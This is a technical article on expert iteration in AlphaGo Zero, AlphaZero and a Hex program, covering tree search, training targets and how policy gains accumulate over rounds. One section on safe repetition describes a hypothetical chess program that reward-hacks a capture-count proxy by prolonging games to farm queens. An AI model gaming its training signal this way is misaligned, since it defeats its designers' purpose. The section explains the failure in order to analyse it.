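# Expert iteration in AlphaZero-style game training: repeated optimization against an exact objective

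## Board games, search and learned players

Expert iteration trains a game-playing program in rounds. In each round, the program plays against itself, using a slow lookahead search to find better moves than its neural network would choose alone. The network, a large adjustable formula that turns a board position into numbers, then trains to choose those moves without the search. The next round starts from the improved network. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learns this way, and so does its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

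Both programs started from random play and reached superhuman strength. Elsewhere in machine learning, a learner optimized hard enough for a score tends to find ways to raise it that defeat its purpose. Oddly, there is no known case of this in either program, despite hundreds of rounds of optimization. The usual explanation is that a game has an exact result that can't be manipulated. This is a good explanation, but it combines several claims, any of which could be false on its own, and separating them requires a few definitions.

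### Games with an exact result

Chess, Go and Hex are two-player, zero-sum games. One side's win is the other side's loss, so a chess game that counts +1 for White counts −1 for Black. They are also games of perfect information, because both players can see everything relevant to the next move. Poker is not, because players can't see each other's hands. Backgammon falls between Go and poker, because both players see the whole board but can't predict the next dice roll.

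Hex is the least familiar of these games and has the simplest rules. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the north edge to the south edge, and White tries to connect the west edge to the east. A finished chain for one side blocks the other, so exactly one player wins, and a few lines of code are enough to determine the winner. This result is an exact outcome, meaning the win, draw or loss that the rules assign to a finished game, which a program computes without judgement or estimation.

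In principle, every position in such a game has a correct value. One can find it by building a tree of all possible continuations, scoring the finished games by the rules, and working backwards, giving each position the best result that the side to move can force. In 2007 researchers did this for checkers, which has about 10^18 positions, and proved that perfect play by both sides gives a draw. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) gives about 10^47 positions for chess and 10^170 for Go, with some 35 moves to choose from in a typical chess position and 250 in a typical Go position. Nobody can finish the calculation for games of that size, so everything a program like AlphaZero learns is a substitute for it.

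### Policies, values and lookahead

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. On an empty 9×9 Hex board, a policy that encodes no knowledge of the game gives each of the 81 cells a probability of 1/81, while a trained network might put most of the probability on a few cells near the centre.

A value estimate is a number that predicts how the game will end from a given position. If White is a queen up in a quiet chess position, White's estimate should be close to +1, a win. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) defines the value of a position as the average reward from following a particular policy from there on. The value therefore depends on the policy. An endgame that a grandmaster is certain to win may give a beginner only an even chance. The value network is the part of the program that learns to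 make these estimates.

These programs look ahead using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which runs many simulations from the current position rather than examining every continuation. Each simulation follows moves through the tree that earlier simulations built, favouring moves that have done well so far and moves that have had few tries. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, it adds the position and evaluates it, either by playing random moves until the game ends or by taking the value network's estimate. It then uses the result to update the average for every move along the path. Simulations concentrate on the moves that keep doing well, and the program plays the move with the most visits.

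Anthony and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per move in Hex. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,600 during training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero. Dividing 1,600 simulations evenly among 250 legal moves would give each move six or seven, which is close to useless, so the search depends almost entirely on the network to direct it towards the few moves worth examining. AlphaGo Zero also dropped the random play-outs. Its search uses learned estimates, and uses an exact outcome only when a simulation reaches the end of the game.

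Self-play means that the program plays both sides of its training games. In chess, one network chooses the moves for both White and Black. This gives the program as many games as computing time allows, against an opponent of its own strength.

Elo is a rating scale for the strength of chess players and, now, programs. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Under the usual formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Because a rating is based on results against other players in the pool, it does not measure how close a player is to perfect play.

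The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For move probabilities p and q, it is the sum over all moves of p × log(p/q). If a search in Go divides its visits 80 to 20 between two moves while the network rates them 50 to 50, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It is zero when the network matches the search exactly. Anthony and colleagues trained their Hex network to minimize this divergence.

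### From checkers to AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues trace the method's basic structure to policy iteration, which Ronald Howard set out in a 1960 book, before any strong game program existed. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating how well the current policy does from each position and changing the policy to pick the moves that the evaluation favours. A computer can do both steps exactly for a small problem by keeping every position in a table, but it has to approximate both for Go.

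In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program at IBM that looked ahead through a tree of moves and estimated the value of the positions at the end of its lookahead with a weighted sum of features he had chosen by hand. As it played, the program adjusted the weights to move its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next, a method now called temporal-difference learning. Sutton, who developed the general theory in the 1980s, called Samuel's program the earliest and best-known use of the idea. In some of the training, two copies of the program played each other. According to annotators of Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, one copy learned after every move while the other kept its weights fixed, and when the learning copy won, the fixed copy took over its weights.

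Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it within 8 to 10 hours of machine time. This was a modest standard, and later versions played well but not at expert level. The survey *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) finds the core principles already present in his program, which combined search with a value function learned by self-play.

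The next big success was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, in the early 1990s. It replaced Samuel's weighted sum of hand-picked features with a neural network that started from small random weights. The reward was zero on every move except a winning one. Sutton and Barto report in *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial from rewards), that the first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves until one side won almost by accident. After about 300,000 games against itself, the program was roughly as good as the best earlier backgammon programs, including one that Tesauro had trained on experts' moves. Later versions added hand-made features and a short lookahead, and by version 3.0 it played at about the level of the best humans.

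For some years nobody could repeat this success in another game, and *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, found no comparable case. Pollack and Blair gave a reason to suspect that the success was partly due to backgammon itself. They used a much cruder form of self-play, in which challengers repeatedly tried to displace the current player. Their program's losses against a strong outside opponent still fell from 100% to about 67% over 20,000 generations. During some stretches, results against that opponent got worse even though new challengers kept displacing the current player, so a player can evidently keep beating its predecessors without getting better at the game.

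One limitation of TD-Gammon's lookahead was that it changed which moves the program played but not how the program learned. The results of the search were not used in training.

Much the same was true of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Its policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. Its value network learned to predict the winners of games the policy network played against itself. DeepMind combined the networks with a tree search only after this training. For the version that played Lee Sedol, DeepMind trained the value network on games played by the whole program, including its search, and repeated this step several times.

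In 2014, Guo and colleagues had trained a network to copy a search that played Atari video games. The network fell well short of the search even with 800,000 examples, and the search didn't use the network, so what the network learned did not improve the search.

Two groups closed that loop independently in 2017. Anthony and colleagues, at University College London, did it for Hex and named the method expert iteration. They call the search the expert and the network its apprentice. Ordinary imitation learning needs a good expert at the start and stops being useful once the apprentice has caught up. In expert iteration, each new apprentice guides the next search, which makes a stronger expert to imitate. Their program started with only the rules and beat MoHex 1.0, the most recent publicly available champion of the Computer Games Olympiad. Silver and colleagues, at DeepMind, had already submitted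 the AlphaGo Zero paper when the first version of the Hex paper came out. They present their algorithm as policy iteration with tree search inside it. Anthony and colleagues estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their Hex program.

### The argument for safe repetition

A designer's goal is often hard to score, so the designer settles for a proxy, a measurable substitute that does not always track the goal. Suppose a chess trainer wants a program to win but does not want to wait for the end of each game to score it. The trainer gives the program one point for capturing a pawn, three for a knight and nine for a queen. At first this works well, because the side that captures more usually wins. With more training, the program stops giving checkmate, because a longer game lets it collect more points. It lets enemy pawns become queens and then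 captures the queens. Its score keeps rising, but it wins a smaller share of its games.

That is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the training signal in a way that defeats its purpose. A trustworthy objective is a training target that stays a correct measure of what the designers want, however hard a learner optimizes it. Exactness alone does not make an objective trustworthy, since the trainer's count of captures is exact and this did not prevent reward hacking.

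Here is the argument that expert iteration escapes the problem in board games. In the second premise, "distillation" means training the network to reproduce immediately what the slow search worked out.

1. Each round yields a better player, because search with the network's guidance chooses better moves than the network does alone.
2. Distillation keeps the gain, so the next search starts from a stronger network and gains accumulate.
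3. The final judge is the exact outcome of finished games, which corrects the learned parts where they are wrong.
4. The opponent improves in step with the player, because the opponent is the player.
5. The player can affect the result only by playing.

Therefore optimization can go on, round after round, without turning against its purpose.

The claims about better search and lasting gains explain why the loop is powerful, but they don't establish that it pursues the right goal. The queen-farming program could satisfy both. Its search would find better ways to farm queens than its network alone, the network would learn them, and every round would make the program better at the wrong thing. The procedure's safety therefore depends on the other three claims, each of which has a weakness that is visible before looking at any results.

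Each game provides one exact outcome, while the search uses the learned value estimate hundreds or thousands of times for every move. Whether the outcomes can correct those estimates depends on which positions the finished games pass through, and an error in a position that never comes up can persist indefinitely. AlphaGo Zero's training offers some encouragement. Three hours in, it captured stones as greedily as a human beginner, and by hour 19 its games showed a grasp of influence and territory. This evidence is limited, however, because those early faults cost it games against itself and so affected the outcomes it trained on.

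Another doubt about self-play is whether it teaches a player to do well against an optimal adversary, which is the goal in a zero-sum game according to *Reinforcement Learning*. The opponent in self-play is only about as good as the player, has had the same training, and quite possibly has the same blind spots. Pollack and Blair's backgammon players are a small-scale example of this problem.

The claim that the player can only play looks the safest of the five. A human chess player can bribe an arbiter or secretly consult a phone. AlphaZero's network produces move probabilities and an estimate of the result, a separate program keeps the moves legal, and the network's outputs cannot change the scoring. Exact scoring alone does not ensure this, because a game with an exact result can still run on software that a player with wider powers could tamper with. The rules must also be closed, which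 means that they fix every available action, its consequences and the result, and give the player no way to affect anything outside the game.

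## One round of expert iteration

Anthony and colleagues write expert iteration as a short loop, which in plain words is:

```
apprentice = a starting policy
expert     = tree search guided by the apprentice
for each round:
    positions  = positions from games the apprentice plays against itself
    targets    = the expert's choice of move in each position
    apprentice = a network trained to predict the targets
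    expert     = tree search guided by the new apprentice
```

The apprentice plays these games without lookahead, so they take little compute. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues kept only one position from each game, because positions from the same game are so alike that a second one adds little information. Using the apprentice's own games also trains the network on the kind of position it will meet when it plays.

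Search takes most of the running time. Each position needs its own search, but no search depends on the result of another, so many machines can share the work.

The basic version trains a new network from scratch in each round and discards the earlier data. An online version keeps the searches from previous rounds, so each round can add fewer new ones and finish sooner. Rebuilding the expert after training takes no further work, because the same search procedure calls the new network instead of the old one.

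AlphaGo Zero collects and searches positions at the same time, running a full search for every move of its self-play games and training on all the positions. As a safeguard that the Hex program lacks, a new network takes over self-play only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. A network no better than the current one would pass this test by luck only about 2% of the time. Anthony and colleagues lacked the resources for such matches and found them unnecessary.

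### How the search spends its simulations

For every move in its search tree, AlphaGo Zero stores three main numbers: the network's probability for the move (P), the number of simulations that have gone through it (N), and the average value those simulations returned (Q). Each simulation selects a path through the tree, adds one position at the end of it, evaluates that position, and uses the result to update N and Q for every move on the path.

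Selection starts from the current position. At each position s along the way, the simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the sum Σ counts the visits to all the moves b from that position. Q favours moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploration. It is proportional to P, so the early simulations go mostly where the network points. Each visit to a move shrinks that move's bonus, while visits to the other moves slowly raise it, so a neglected move becomes more attractive over time. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts against Q.

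Selection ends when the path reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds the position and, unless the game is over, calls the network once to get the move probabilities P and a value estimate v between −1 and +1.

To back up the result, the program adds one visit to every move on the path and includes v in that move's average. It reverses the sign of v at every other move, because what is good for White is bad for Black.

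The Hex search also plays games out to the end with random moves. Its network bonus, 100 × P/(1 + N), differs in that it does not grow as other moves gain visits. A separate exploration term makes the search try every move from the current position at least once.

### Ten simulations from one position

Suppose White is considering three moves in a chess position. Move A captures a pawn, B castles and C retreats a knight. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 1. The table shows each move's score at the start of a simulation, the move the simulation follows and the value it returns, always from White's side. The values are invented.

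| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.22 | B | +0.3 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.24 | B | +0.3 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.26 | A | −0.5 |
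| 9 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.28 | B | +0.3 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.30 | B | +0.3 |

All three scores start at zero, because the bonus contains the total number of visits and there have been none. In this example, ties go to the move with the highest probability, so the first simulation tries A, the capture. The network's estimate for the resulting position is +0.1, slightly favourable to White. The second simulation goes one move deeper, to Black's reply, which attacks the capturing piece, and the estimate falls to −0.2. The average for A is now −0.05, and the third simulation tries castling instead.

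B then keeps its lead until the eighth simulation. By then A has gone five simulations without a visit, and its bonus has grown enough for the search to select it again. This simulation goes deeper still and shows that White loses the piece.

After ten simulations, A has three visits, B has seven and C has none. The visit shares are therefore 30%, 70% and 0%, compared with the network's probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the averages stay the same, C gets its first visit by the eighteenth simulation.

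The search reversed the network's preference by applying the same network to positions further ahead, where the drawbacks of the capture were easier to detect. No simulation reached the end of a game, so the reversal is only as reliable as the network's value estimates. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement (2023)* states that search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are sufficiently accurate.

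### What the network learns from the search

AlphaGo Zero converts the visit counts into a set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, it also records the result z for each position, as +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's value estimate and p is its set of move probabilities.

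The term (z − v)² penalizes the difference between the game's result, z, and the network's value estimate, v. If the network estimated +0.1 for White and White lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.1)², or 1.21.

The term −π · log p penalizes the network for giving a low probability to moves that the search visited often. In the chess example it starts at −(0.3 × log 0.6 + 0.7 × log 0.3), which is about 1.00 with natural logarithms. It falls to its minimum of about 0.61 when the network's probabilities match the search's shares. The difference, about 0.39, is the KL divergence between the search's shares and the network's starting probabilities.

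The term c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by c = 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from memorizing its training examples. This c is unrelated to the exploration constant in the search.

The result of the game appears only in the value term. The network's move probabilities are trained to match the search's choices regardless of who won, so the network learns to copy mistaken searches as well as correct ones. Game results can correct recurring mistakes in move choice, but mainly by changing the value estimates that later searches use.

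A simpler target would be the single move the search chose. Guo and colleagues had used this target for Atari games. Anthony and colleagues compared it with visit shares in Hex by training one network on each target, using the same 100,000 searches. Each network failed to predict the search's chosen move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the other.

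The likely reason is that visit shares reflect how serious a mistake is. Suppose one search divides its 10,000 simulations 5,050 to 4,950 between two moves, and another divides them 9,900 to 100. The single-move target penalizes the network equally in both positions for picking the other move. With visit shares, the penalty is small in the close case and large in the clear one, so training concentrates on the decisions that matter. Visit shares also give the network useful probabilities for the moves the search did not choose, and the next round's search depends on these probabilities.

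### Temperature and root noise

If the program always played the most visited move, its self-play games would tend to follow the same few lines. AlphaGo Zero avoids this by choosing each move with a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. At τ = 1, the program in the chess example plays A 30% of the time and B 70%. Setting τ = 0.5 squares the counts, which changes the probabilities to 16% and 84%. As τ approaches zero, the program always plays B.

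AlphaGo Zero sets the temperature τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each self-play game, to reach a variety of positions, and close to zero after that. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes another common schedule, which lowers the temperature over the course of training.

Temperature makes no difference to a move that the search never visits. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 0.001. After 1,600 simulations with c = 1, its bonus is only 0.001 × √1,600, or 0.04. If another move keeps a score above that, the search never tries the good move. Its visit share is then zero, so training lowers its probability further, and the network's low initial estimate can persist round after round.

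To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the root of the search tree, which is the current position. The network's probabilities get 75% of the weight and the noise gets 25%. The noise is a random set of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which is set so that each draw puts most of the probability on a few moves. A move with a probability of 0.001 can therefore jump to nearly 0.25 in some searches. The search then examines the move and drops it if it turns out badly. Anthony and colleagues used no root noise because their search tries every move from the root anyway, and they say they do not know whether it would help in Hex.

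### The experiments in Hex

Anthony and colleagues ran all their experiments on a 9×9 board. They first trained a network to imitate a tree search that started with no knowledge beyond the rules. After the first 100,000 searches, they added three more batches of the same size on positions from the network's own games, and the network gained another 120 Elo. Playing without lookahead, it then won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned to imitate.

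Next they put this network inside the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search at the same number of simulations. Calling the network doubled the time each search took, so a fair comparison should also give the plain search twice as many simulations. With twice as many, the plain search won only 56% of games against its original version. The network added about 600 Elo points, compared with about 40 from doubling the simulations.

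This is strong evidence that a trained network makes a better expert, though it covers only one improvement. To test repeated rounds, they compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses no search. REINFORCE plays complete games, then makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. This also makes good moves in lost games less likely, an error that averages out only over a large number of games. DeepMind had used REINFORCE for the self-play stage of AlphaGo's policy network.

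All the programs in this comparison started from the best imitation network, had the same architecture and used no value network. The basic version of expert iteration ran for three rounds of 243,000 searches each. One online version added 24,300 searches per round and trained on the latest 243,000, while another kept all its data, which grew by 10% each round. Over five training runs of each method, expert iteration learned stronger policies than REINFORCE for the same number of network evaluations. It improved in every round and varied little between runs. The online versions did clearly better than the basic one, and keeping all the data seemed to help slightly.

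Anthony and colleagues attribute this stability to the search. A network that learns directly from its games can come to rely on the mistakes of its current opponent. A search considers several replies to each move it recommends, so it gives a low rating to a plan that works against only one of them. In the chess example, the capture would keep working against an opponent who always missed the counterattack, but the search would still find the counterattack and rate the capture lower.

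The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because expert iteration and REINFORCE also differ in what the network trains on. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-play can be stable without tree search. Its method replaces the search with a formula that shifts the network's move probabilities towards moves with a higher learned value, while limiting the size of the change and keeping the probabilities spread out. The network then trains to match the result, so the method keeps the outline of expert iteration, but its expert needs much less computation.

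After training with the same amount of game simulation, this program won 98% of its 11×11 Hex games against a fixed opponent, while AlphaZero won 8%. Both used tree search in these matches. The program needed the restraints in the formula to train stably. Without the term that keeps the probabilities spread out, its win rate in a small version of shogi rose to 75% and then fell. Ota and colleagues claim only faster learning, and say AlphaZero might still end up stronger with far more computation.

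Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, go further and train only a value network. For each position, the training target is the best value the player can reach in one move, according to the current network. None of their 20 training runs on 7×7 Hex became unstable. Looking one move ahead, the program won about 69% of its games against their AlphaZero with 512 simulations per move. It lost narrowly in Connect Four and was weaker than a search-based opponent in Othello and 9×9 Go. They have not tried full-size Go or chess, and they suggest that search may matter more for choosing moves in play than for learning values.

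So tree search is one way to keep self-play stable, and small games don't require it. Expert iteration beat REINFORCE, but that is only one earlier alternative, so the comparison doesn't show that search is essential.

### The matches against MoHex

For their strongest program, Anthony and colleagues also trained the network to estimate values. They began value training after about 550,000 searches and ran about 7.4 million more. To save computation, they trained the value estimates on the apprentice's fast games, whereas AlphaGo Zero learns values from games played with search. The program was clearly stronger than a version trained for the same time without value estimates.

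The final program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a specialized Hex program that can prove some moves inferior and remove them from its search, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. It won 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. It won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and an endgame solver running alongside, although the new program needed only about 0.3 seconds per search.

Anthony and colleagues played these matches against MoHex 1.0, but out-of-date documentation led them to report the opponent as MoHex 2.0, an error they corrected in a later revision. The abstract in the conference proceedings describes MoHex as the previous state of the art. They put MoHex 2.0 about 250 Elo points above version 1.0 on an 11×11 board, and say the difference is usually slightly smaller on smaller boards. A 75.3% score corresponds to a lead of only about 190 points, so these matches do not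 show that the program would have beaten MoHex 2.0. Anthony and colleagues conclude that it is competitive with the best search programs, but that they can't say whether it is better, particularly on the 11×11 and 13×13 boards used in tournaments.

*Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) used expert iteration with a different kind of lookahead, which adjusts the network during each search instead of building a tree. The resulting program beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273 on a 9×9 board, using 800 simulations per move to MoHex's 10,000. This shows that expert iteration can beat that version of MoHex, but not whether the 2017 program could, and it leaves the question of larger boards open.

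### What limits the gain from one round

Anthony and colleagues identify two limits on progress per round. The first is the expert's lead over the apprentice, which caps the gain because the new apprentice learns by imitating the expert. The second is the share of that lead the new apprentice retains. If the expert is 300 Elo points stronger and the new apprentice retains 60% of that lead, the apprentice gains 180 points in that round.

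The expert's lead over the network can shrink as the network improves. In the 2019 experiments on 9×9 Hex, adding an 800-simulation tree search raised the rating of a network from early in training by 481 points, one from halfway through by 244, and the final one by 171. A better network makes fewer mistakes for the search to correct, and there may also be little room left for improvement on a small board.

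In full-size Go, AlphaGo Zero's network still played far better with search than without it after 40 days of training. Silver and colleagues rated the final network at 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it, a difference of 2,130 points.

Sometimes the expert is no better than the network. If the search in the chess example had stopped after two simulations, both visits would have gone to the losing capture, and the training target for that move would have been 100%, further from the right answer than the network's original 60%. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle (2026)* notes that AlphaZero does not guarantee an improvement when the number of simulations is small.

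A later variant called Gumbel AlphaZero addresses this problem. As *MiniZero (2023)* describes it, the search picks a few candidate moves at random, favouring those the network rates highly. It divides the first simulations among them, drops the worse half of the moves and repeats with the remaining ones. With so few simulations, visit shares are a poor guide to move quality, so the network trains on a target calculated from the moves' estimated values.

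How much the apprentice learns from the search depends on its size, its training target, and the number and variety of positions it is trained on. It does not need to copy every move. After its first 100,000 examples, the Hex network still chose a different move from the search nearly half the time, but with more data it matched the search's playing strength. Late in training, networks playing without lookahead comfortably beat the full search programs from earlier rounds.

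With a fixed amount of computation, making the expert stronger can reduce how much of its skill the apprentice retains. A billion simulations are enough for 100,000 searches of 10,000 simulations each, or for a million searches of 1,000. The longer searches make a stronger expert but give the network a tenth as many positions to learn from. Anthony and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the expert and the apprentice together.

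## How gains add up over many rounds

In each round of expert iteration, the search changes the network's policy, and the next search starts from the changed policy. Whether hundreds of rounds produce a much stronger player depends on how far each round moves the policy, and on whether later rounds move it further in the same direction or back. This is hard to see from the search formula, which DeepMind's researchers designed by hand and which only selects the next move to examine. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that the formula approximately solves a standard optimization problem. The solution to that problem can be used to calculate the effect of one round and then of many.

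### The policy that the visit counts approximate

The visit shares from an AlphaZero search approximate the policy y that maximizes

q · y − λ KL[π, y]

Here π is the network's policy in the current position, and q lists the average value the search has found for each move. The product q · y is the average value for a player who picks moves with the probabilities in y. The second term subtracts the KL divergence between π and y, weighted by λ, to penalize departures from the network's policy. Without this penalty, the best y would put all its probability on the move with the highest value.

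Grill and colleagues give the penalty weight λ as c × √N / (|A| + N), where c is the exploration constant, N is the number of simulations and |A| is the number of legal moves. Once N is much larger than |A|, this is close to c/√N, so four times as many simulations halve λ. A short search therefore stays close to the network's policy, and longer searches rely more on the values they have found.

The maximizing policy gives each move a the probability

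λ × π(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is the number, larger than every q, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the chess example with ten simulations, the average values were −0.2 for the capture, +0.3 for castling and 0, the starting value, for the knight retreat that the search never tried. The formula gives these moves 24%, 70% and 6%. Their visit shares were 30%, 70% and 0%, which is already close after only ten simulations. The main difference is that the exact policy never reduces a move's probability to zero.

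*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a simple reason why the search's visit shares match the exact policy. Under the exact policy, all moves have essentially the same score, counting both the average value and the exploration bonus. When one move's score rises above the others, the search visits that move, which shrinks its bonus and brings its score back towards the rest. The search therefore keeps correcting its visit shares towards the exact policy.

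Grill and colleagues prove a version of this. Each simulation visits the move where an extra visit would increase the objective fastest, and never a move whose share of visits is already above its probability under the exact policy. If the exact policy stayed fixed during a search with 35 legal moves and 800 simulations, every move's visit share would end up within about four percentage points of that probability. They prove a similar result for UCT, an older search formula that originally used no network, with a different distance measure in place of the KL divergence.

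### Raising a good move from 1%

Suppose a position offers two moves. One wins by force and has a value of 1, but the network gives it a probability of only 0.01. The other leads to an even position with a value of 0. With c = 1 and 100 simulations, λ is about 0.1, and α has to satisfy

0.1 × 0.01 / (α − 1) + 0.1 × 0.99 / α = 1

The solution is α ≈ 1.00111, which gives the winning move a probability of 0.001/0.00111, or about 0.90. If the network learns this target exactly, a single round raises the move's probability from 1% to about 90%.

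This calculation assumes that the search has the right values from the start, but a real search assigns a value of zero to any move it has not tried. In this example the winning move's bonus is so small that the search first visits it on the 100th simulation. After 100 simulations the move has one visit, a share of 1%, and the round has gained nothing. Almost every later simulation goes to the winning move, but it takes about 1,000 simulations in total for its share to reach 90%. AlphaGo Zero's root noise sometimes shortens this wait.

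Grill and colleagues identify this lag as a weakness of visit counts and propose using the exact policy instead in the search, as the training target, and for choosing which moves to play. They tested the change on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of its environment instead of the rules. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the exact policy did much better than visit counts with five simulations per decision. The two performed similarly from about 24 simulations. With five simulations, most of the improvement came from the better training target. With 50, the small remaining advantage came mostly from using the exact policy in the search.

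These experiments used a reduced version of MuZero and covered only video games and simulated physical control. Frankston and Howard later tested the idea on the board games Connect Four, Othello, and Dots and Boxes. Their program calculates the exact policy at every position in the search tree, working back from the end of each line of play to the current position.

They illustrate this with a one-player game. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1, while going right leads to a second choice, between rewards of −3 and 2. A network with no preferences would value going right at the average, −0.5, and go left. With about 1,000 simulations, the exact policy at the second choice gives the reward of 2 a probability of 99.6%, which raises the value of going right to about 1.98. At the first choice, the policy then goes right 98.4% of the time. A gain at one point in the tree improves the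 decision above it, so gains accumulate within a single search as well as between rounds.

Frankston and Howard's program distributes its simulations in advance, in proportion to the network's probabilities. It can therefore send positions to the network in large batches, but it can't shift simulations toward a move that turns out well. With 256 simulations on each side, it lost to the standard search in Othello by an average of four discs over 64 games. With 512, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and took less than a tenth of the time per game. Networks trained with it matched those from standard training in about a third of the time. This supports Grill and colleagues' account of the search, because a program can learn equally well from the policy that the visit counts are supposed to approximate. Frankston and Howard have not reported results for chess or Go.

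### Ten rounds with a moving anchor

To follow the policy over many rounds, it helps to use a simpler rule. Reversing the order of the two policies in the KL penalty, so that it becomes KL[y, π], gives

π′(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(q(a)/λ)

where π′ is the new policy and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. Frankston and Howard think this version probably punishes the least-favoured moves too much. For λ = 0.1 it would take the winning move from 1% to 99.6% in one round instead of to 90%. Its advantage is that repeated rounds are easy to calculate. If q stays the same, each round multiplies by exp(q/λ) again, so K rounds multiply by exp(Kq/λ). This is exactly the result of one round with a penalty of λ/K. Ten rounds with a heavy penalty therefore change the policy as much as one round with a penalty a tenth as large.

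With λ = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the winning move by e, about 2.72. The table shows how the move's probability grows from a starting value of 1%.

| Round | Probability of the winning move | KL divergence from the previous round | KL divergence from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
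| 7 | 92% | 0.05 | 3.94 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

After ten rounds, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is 4.56, although no single round moves it by more than about 0.12 and the ten steps add up to only about 0.49. Unlike ordinary distance, total KL divergence can exceed the sum of the steps, so keeping each step small does not guarantee a small total.

The result also holds with AlphaZero's original penalty in place of the simpler rule. With λ = 1, each round changes the winning move's probability in this example to its square root. The probability rises from 1% to 10% in the first round, then to 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%, and reaches 99.6% in the tenth.

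Gains accumulate because each round penalizes distance from the latest policy. If every round penalized distance from the first policy instead, each would solve the same problem again, and the winning move would reach 2.7% under the simpler rule and stay there. Some machine learning safeguards work this way, limiting how far optimization can move a program from a fixed policy that people already trust. Expert iteration lacks that protection because each round replaces the policy from which the limit is measured.

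The calculation is the same whether or not q is correct. If the move with an estimated value of 1 is actually a blunder, ten rounds will still raise its probability from 1% to 99.6%. Under the simpler rule, undoing this takes another ten rounds with the values reversed, and the search must also look at the better move, whose probability has fallen to 0.4%. The speed at which a move's probability rises therefore shows how consistently the search favours it, but is no evidence that the move is good.

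In real training, q changes as the program plays more games, and AlphaGo Zero abandoned preferences that earlier rounds had built up. In its first training run, the corner sequence it played most often at ten hours contained a weak move. By 47 hours it favoured a sequence common among human professionals, and later a new variation of its own. AlphaGo Zero's anchor also moves more smoothly than in the table, because its network trains on the latest 500,000 games, which span about 20 rounds of 25,000 games each.

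### The training runs of 2017

The calculation shows how gains can accumulate, but we need experiments to know how much they do. The best-known evidence comes from DeepMind's two AlphaGo Zero runs and three AlphaZero runs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported the AlphaZero runs a few weeks after the AlphaGo Zero results. Later work, such as Frankston and Howard's, starts from the same procedure and tries to make it more efficient.

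| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 1,600 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 1,600 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 800 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 800 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 800 |

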